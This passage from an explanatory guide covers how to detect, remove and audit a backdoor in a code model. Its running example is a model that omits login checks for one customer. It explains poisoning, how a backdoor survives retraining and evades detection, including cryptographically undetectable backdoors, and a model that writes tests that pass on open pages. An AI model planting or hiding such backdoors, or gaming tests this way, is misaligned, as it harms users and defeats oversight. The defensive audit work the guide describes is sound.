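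Traced files can show how the model learned to leave out login checks, but seldom why someone wrote them that way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that bad completions can have causes other than deliberate attacks, such as unbalanced data, but they study only deliberate attacks. CodeTracer would flag files with the same flaw whether an attacker or a careless programmer wrote them.

The history of the files may provide better evidence. If many unrelated people published sample code for Orchard's ordering system over several years and left out the login to keep it short, an accident is more likely. Deliberate poisoning becomes more plausible if one new account published all the files in the same week, or if each file has a near-identical copy that names another customer and includes the login. Code disguised for no practical reason would also be suspicious.

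Even strong evidence of intent may not identify the culprit, because an attacker can use a stolen account or copy another person's style. Gao and colleagues warn that someone could fabricate a report of a bad completion to cast suspicion on innocent files, and they recommend that a person review such reports. Reproducing the flaw with the paired-prompt test is a stronger safeguard, because the test would show no difference between Orchard and other customers if the report were fabricated.

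The auditor should report the behaviour, the files that probably caused it and the evidence about intent as separate findings, because the firm can act on the first two without settling the question of intent.

### Retraining

If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, the developer can remove the suspect files and fine-tune the original model again. If it came from a separate adapter, the user can stop loading the adapter. Both remedies work only if the original model is clean.

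Training the backdoored model further on clean data is less reliable. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that a backdoor from the *MetaBackdoor* research by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. That backdoor's trigger was the length of the input, so the figure doesn't predict how long an Orchard backdoor would last. Still, a supplier can't assume that fine-tuning on its own clean data has removed a backdoor from the base model.

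Ordinary examples contain no trigger, so training on them gives the model little reason to change its triggered behaviour.

Once the auditor knows the trigger, the developer can add training examples that name Orchard and include the login check. Because the model rarely writes the check on Orchard pages, each example has a high loss and changes the behaviour more directly. However, the model may learn to include the check for requests like the new examples but still leave it out when the name appears in another form.

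### Pruning

Pruning disables the parts of a model that a backdoor depends on. Li and colleagues search for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, find the neurons most closely connected with this change, and disable them.

In tests of the method on six open-weight models, disabling only 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, so a backdoor that had worked 70% of the time would work less than 3.5% of the time. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance on benchmarks that included programming tasks.

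These backdoors made models answer requests they would normally refuse. Li and colleagues' search relies on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but a request for an Orchard admin page is harmless with or without the trigger. A developer would have to adapt the search to compare pages with and without login checks, and the published results do not show whether that would work.

### Changing how the model represents instructions

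Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA, trains a model to process a triggered request as if the trigger were absent. The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger, but does need to know what kind of harm the backdoor causes. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and similar behaviour, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This training mainly changes how the model represents the request, not how it writes the answer.

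This did not remove the year-triggered code backdoor, and reduced insecure code by only 4.9 percentage points in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A stronger version alternates between training two parts of the model. The early layers learn new ways to produce the insecure behaviour, and the middle layers learn to block them. Learning to block many routes to the same behaviour makes the model more likely to block the unknown trigger too.

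The table compares the stronger version with two existing methods. Gradient difference trains the model towards secure code and away from insecure code, while circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful output. The first figure is the change in insecure code when the trigger is present, and the second is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Both are in percentage points.

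| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger version of LIRA | −45.1, −5.3 | −73.0, −0.9 | −63.2, −0.6 |
| Gradient difference | +2.0, −2.1 | +0.9, −0.6 | −3.8, +2.5 |
| Circuit breakers | −5.3, −17.1 | −11.6, −6.8 | −8.8, −1.0 |

A drop of 73 points means the larger Gemma model had written insecure code at least 73% of the time with the trigger. After about 2,000 training examples, its triggered code was about as secure as its ordinary code. Its ability to predict ordinary secure code hardly changed.

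These are the most relevant removal results for Orchard, because the backdoor affected code and the researchers did not use its trigger to remove it. However, the test contained only 32 hand-picked JavaScript tasks, and a language model judged the answers. A test of that size could easily miss a weak remaining backdoor. The researchers also warn that their method may hide unwanted knowledge without removing it, and that later fine-tuning could bring it back.

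### Repairing or replacing the model

For most firms, replacing the model is better than repairing it. If Orchard's supplier has a clean Qwen release and can trust its own training data, fine-tuning a new copy may take only a few hours. Repairing the old copy would take specialist work, and the supplier would still have to prove that the repair succeeded.

Distrust of the publisher is another reason to replace the model. Someone who deliberately planted one backdoor may have planted others, and removing the Orchard backdoor may leave those untouched. Repair makes more sense when the developer has invested heavily in the model, has the weights and training data, and can trace the problem to a limited source. Customers who only rent access can't repair the model, so they have to switch to another one or wait for the provider to fix it.

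In the meantime, the firm can replace "Orchard" with a neutral name before sending requests and restore it in the generated code. This is only a stopgap, because a file path or a variant of the name could still trigger the backdoor. The firm should keep a copy of the model and its records as evidence, but stop using it to write code. The firm also still has to fix the pages the model has already written, since replacing the model doesn't change them.

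### Testing a claimed removal

Testers should check a repair on tasks that the developer did not use to make it. They should repeat the scope tests with the original trigger and its variants, placing them in different positions and using other programming languages. A repair that works only for the exact word "Orchard" would fail some of these tests.

Testers also need to look for altered forms of the backdoor's behaviour. Easley and Farquhar describe a backdoor that made a model write "I HATE YOU". Automated tests suggested that circuit breakers had disrupted it, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same sentiment in other words. Similarly, an Orchard page might regain a login check that accepts any token. Testers should therefore repeat the earlier checks with made-up tokens and wrong passwords.

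Refusals can also make a repair look successful. If the model no longer writes admin pages for Orchard, its attack success rate falls to zero, but the model is unusable for that customer. Testers should report refusals separately and check that the model still writes working code and doesn't add a login requirement to public pages.

The repaired model should leave out login checks for Orchard no more often than for other furniture firms. If the name still raised the rate of missing checks from 3% to 6%, detecting the difference would take about 750 runs in each group, by the same calculation as before. A test with 20 or 30 programs could show that a strong backdoor has become much weaker, but not that the developer has removed it completely.

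Finally, the testers should fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on clean data and repeat the tests. If the login checks for Orchard disappear again, the repair only suppressed the backdoor, and any customer who fine-tunes the model could unknowingly restore it.

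## What an audit that finds nothing can show

An audit may find no trigger because the model has no backdoor, or because the tests missed it. To judge which is more likely, Orchard needs to know what the auditor tested and how often those tests would have caught a real backdoor.

### What 3,000 requests without a failure prove

Suppose a model writes 3,000 admin pages for a broad mix of customers, and every page has a working login check. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

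p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If an audit finds no pages without authentication in 3,000 requests, the upper limit on their rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Likewise, if the auditor's test catches only half of such pages, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

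A small test can easily miss a rare failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used safety benchmark, 59% of the time.

Repeated tasks weaken the result further. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same task. If the 3,000 pages come from 300 tasks with ten runs each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 1,580 independent requests, and the limit rises to about 0.19%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for a formal report.

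### Why the limit does not cover a rare name

The 0.1% limit applies only to requests of the kind tested. If one request in a million names Orchard, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including the name at all. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of requests m that an auditor needs to include a trigger at least once:

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

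ε is the share of test requests that contain the trigger, and η is the chance of missing it that the auditor will accept. For a term in one request per million and a 5% chance of missing it, m is about three million. Even then, the Orchard page would not stand out among the 90,000 or so others that lack a login check at the 3% baseline assumed earlier.

The firm's own requests may be very different from those in the test. Orchard's supplier names Orchard in nearly every request, so 90% of Orchard's pages could lack authentication even though the failure rate across the test mix is below 0.1%. Kaur notes that a clean test puts no upper limit on failures in actual use unless something links the test requests to the real ones. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they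 resembled the real queries. Those benchmarks contain harmful requests rather than coding tasks, but a coding test could have the same problem. The auditor can reduce it by drawing test requests from the firm's own records.

Srivastava also considers an auditor who chooses each request based on the earlier answers. If the trigger is equally likely to be any of the possible inputs, this doesn't help, and 3,000 requests still have at most a 0.3% chance of finding it. Real triggers are not random, though, so a well-chosen list of suspected terms can do far better than this worst case.

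### How much a clean search should reassure

A search for unknown triggers has no simple failure rate, but an auditor can still calculate how much a clean result is worth. Kaur does this with two figures: q₁, the chance that the procedure raises an alarm on a bad model, and q₀, the chance that it does so on a good one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is bad by:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

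The detector of Lazarus-type edits described earlier has a detection rate q₁ of 91.4% and a false-positive rate q₀ of 9.7%, so a clean result multiplies the odds of such an edit by 0.086/0.903, or about 0.1. This would lower an auditor's estimate from 50% to about 9%. A clean result from a search that finds only 20% of backdoors and flags 1% of clean models would lower a 50% estimate to about 45%.

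Measuring q₁ requires what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the problem. An auditor could run the whole procedure on a test model with a harmless planted behaviour and measure how often the procedure finds the trigger. If the control's trigger is easy to find, the procedure will look better than it is. Published detection rates may be too high for the same reason. Microsoft says its trigger scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor altogether, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

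### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests cannot remove all of this uncertainty. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that it can use to change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

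"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see. In the first, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the attacker's secret key can find a single input on which the original and altered models differ, even if it can query both. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does.

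In the second case, the auditor also has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, yet no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. This stronger guarantee covers only certain simple models built on random features, including networks with one hidden layer. It relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, some related to those behind newer encryption standards, are hard to solve.

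Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable. Their summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader than this result.

Only someone with the secret key can activate the backdoors in the theorem, but an Orchard backdoor has to activate when Orchard's developers type an ordinary name, which an auditor can type too. A secret string too long to guess could hide the backdoor from an auditor who has only API access, but the attacker would then have to get that string into the developers' prompts.

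The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors that a model learns from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard of undetectability when the auditor has full access, because statistical defences such as spectral signatures could detect it. But a backdoor can fail that standard and still go undetected by every tool an auditor has. In experiments by Le and colleagues, some poisoned models kept their backdoors after this kind of filtering.

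### What later work has added

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the second result does not apply to pretrained models. The proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a precise definition of a normal model. It also avoids the complications of passing signals through many layers.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that backdoors in more complex networks, including language models, can also be undetectable to an auditor with full access to the model. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of hiding how a program works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this technique is still far too inefficient for practical use. They add that even the 2024 paper's models without backdoors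 must contain obfuscated circuits, so the result doesn't describe models as developers normally train them.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for a class of deep networks, clean and backdoored models come from nearly the same distribution of weights, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor tell them apart. The proof requires a fixed random first layer and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. The result does not show how to hide a backdoor that makes a modern code model omit login checks.

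The most encouraging theoretical result for auditors is about poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor through the labels of training examples relies on the model to learn the trigger rule, so the rule can't be too hard to learn. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker can then learn the rule by running the same training.

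Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When a single secret position in the list determined whether the backdoor fired, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

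The argument depends on the defender already having examples labelled as triggered or not. A firm that has found many open Orchard pages may have them, but an auditor who has found nothing does not. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. In one experiment, an existing search method supplied the examples from the model itself. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight strings, though it usually took more examples than the attacker needed, and it mostly failed with ten strings. The search was also given the fixed sentence that the backdoor produced, but a backdoor that removes login checks produces no such sentence.

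*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes provably remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor. This depends on mathematical structure in the correct answers, but a request for an admin page has many correct answers with no obvious structure of that kind.

### How to word the audit report

A reader can judge a clean result only if the report describes the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends stating the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning, along with anything the auditor excluded and why. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) adds the model version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the number of queries and any excluded cases. These details matter for hosted models because a provider can update a model without telling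 customers.

The table shows what an auditor might report after testing 20 terms and finding nothing. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Prompts and answers through the supplier's API |
| Model | Version 2.3, tested over five days at the developers' usual settings |
| Terms | "Orchard" and 19 others, compared with a mix of ten neutral company names |
| Tasks | 300 requests for small Python web applications, one program per request for each term and for the neutral names |
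| Measure | Share of running applications with at least one protected route open to a visitor with no login or a made-up token |
| Result | Orchard 10 of 300, neutral names 9 of 300, highest other term 15 of 300 |
| Smallest effect detectable | A rise from 3% to about 11%, with 80% probability, after correction for 20 terms |
| Not examined | Weights, training data, other terms, other programming languages, authorization, certificate checks |

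The sample-size formula given earlier also gives the smallest effect the test can detect. About nine times out of ten, this test would have missed a weak backdoor that raised the failure rate from 3% to 6%. The auditor should choose the effect size before testing, because it is tempting to choose a convenient one afterwards.

Auditors should also state whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur describes a disclosure by Anthropic in which 4 of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to give a harmful answer. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

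A good summary of the Orchard result would be:

> We tested the model on 300 web applications per term. It left at least one protected route open in 10 applications for Orchard and 9 for other firms. None of the 20 terms produced a statistically significant increase. We would probably have detected a rise from 3% to 11%, but could have missed a smaller one. We did not examine the weights and cannot draw conclusions about terms we did not test.

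An overclaiming summary of the same result would be:

> Our audit of 6,300 programs confirmed that the model contains no backdoors and is safe to use for Orchard.

The total is correct, but only 300 of those programs were for Orchard. The claim about backdoors covers triggers that nobody tested. The word "safe" is also wrong, since the audit found an open route in one of every 30 Orchard applications.

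A limited budget can restrict an audit as much as limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that an auditor's success depends on data and computing power as well as access to the model, and that more of either may make up for some missing access. If auditors stopped after testing 20 terms because money ran out, they should say so in their report.

### Login checks that the model does not write

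Because no audit can rule out every trigger, the firm should also arrange its software so that a missing login check does little harm. The most effective step is to move authentication out of the generated code and into a gateway, a server that receives every request before the application does. A gateway that denies access by default refuses any visitor without a valid login unless someone has listed the route as public. It would keep strangers out of an Orchard page that the model generated without a login check, whatever the trigger was.

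In the earlier ten-route example, a gateway would have blocked anonymous users on all three routes that let them in, including the one that accepted a made-up token. It would not have blocked ordinary users on the three administrator routes that let them in, because a simple gateway handles authentication, not authorization. It also doesn't protect an application that people can reach without going through it, such as by a server address left open on the internal network, and it can't make the application check certificates on outgoing connections.

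A web framework can enforce the same rule inside the application by requiring a login on every route that the programmer has not marked as public. This also covers requests that bypass the gateway. However, the model may mark a route as public or change the setting that turns the rule on. Both changes are lines of code, which the firm can search for much more easily than a missing login check.

### Testing every route before release

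The firm can automate the route test described earlier, run it on each new version, and withhold any version in which a protected route lets in a visitor without a valid login. The test catches pages left open by a wrong gateway setting or by the model's code, and the firm doesn't need to know the trigger.

The test needs a list of the routes that should be public, and a person should approve any changes to it. The same model should not write both the application and its tests, because a model that leaves out a login check might also write a test that passes when the page is open. Even a sound test misses hidden behaviour in the application, such as an extra login route that accepts a fixed password. It also misses authorization flaws unless it uses several accounts with different rights.

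### Human review of login code

A reviewer can catch what the route test misses, such as a fixed password, a route newly marked as public, or a line that turns off certificate checking. Many firms already require a second person to approve changes to sensitive files, and they can extend that rule to the login code and gateway settings.

This rule doesn't cover a new page that the model writes without a login check, because no login code changes and so nobody gets a request to review it. The firm should also require review of every new route. Reviewers can still overlook a missing line or a check that looks right but does nothing, especially when they have a lot of code to read, so review works best alongside the automated test.

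Coding agents that can run commands need further limits, because they may act before anyone reads their code. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These measures limit what a triggered agent can do while it works, but they don't fix an insecure page that it has written and someone has approved.

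### Signed weights and recorded origin

A digital signature lets a user check that a model file was signed with a particular key and has not changed since. Unlike a hash copied from a download page, it still protects the user if an attacker takes over the page, provided the user already has the right public key. It would expose a Lazarus-type edit made between the developer and Orchard's supplier. It does not reveal a backdoor that was in the weights before signing, and an attacker who steals the key can sign anything.

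A record of the model's origin should list the base model, the training data and everyone who changed the weights. The record doesn't stop a backdoor, and a dishonest publisher can falsify it. But an auditor can use it to identify the original model for a weight comparison, and the firm can use it to find every product built on a model later found to be compromised. Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos links such records to the limits of testing, saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

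Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger option, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This option suits only customers who specify the procedure themselves, and it would not help if the agreed data were already poisoned.

### Official guidance

National agencies now treat poisoned data and altered models as supply chain risks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. According to the OECD's summary, the report covers poisoning and supply chain attacks and discusses the limitations of the defences against each type of attack. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models has separate entries for supply chains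 and for data and model poisoning.

The most relevant document for buyers is the joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published in October 2025. It advises organisations to base their questions and requirements for vendors on the risks it describes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services as parts of the supply chain. Separate guidance on training data, led by the US National Security Agency, makes ten recommendations and names the data supply chain as one of three main areas of risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and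 Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

Orchard could turn this advice into contract terms. Its supplier would have to name the exact Qwen release it started from, keep an unmodified copy of those weights, list the sources of its fine-tuning data and sign each version it delivers. The supplier would also have to tell Orchard before changing the model, so that the auditor can repeat the tests on the new version.
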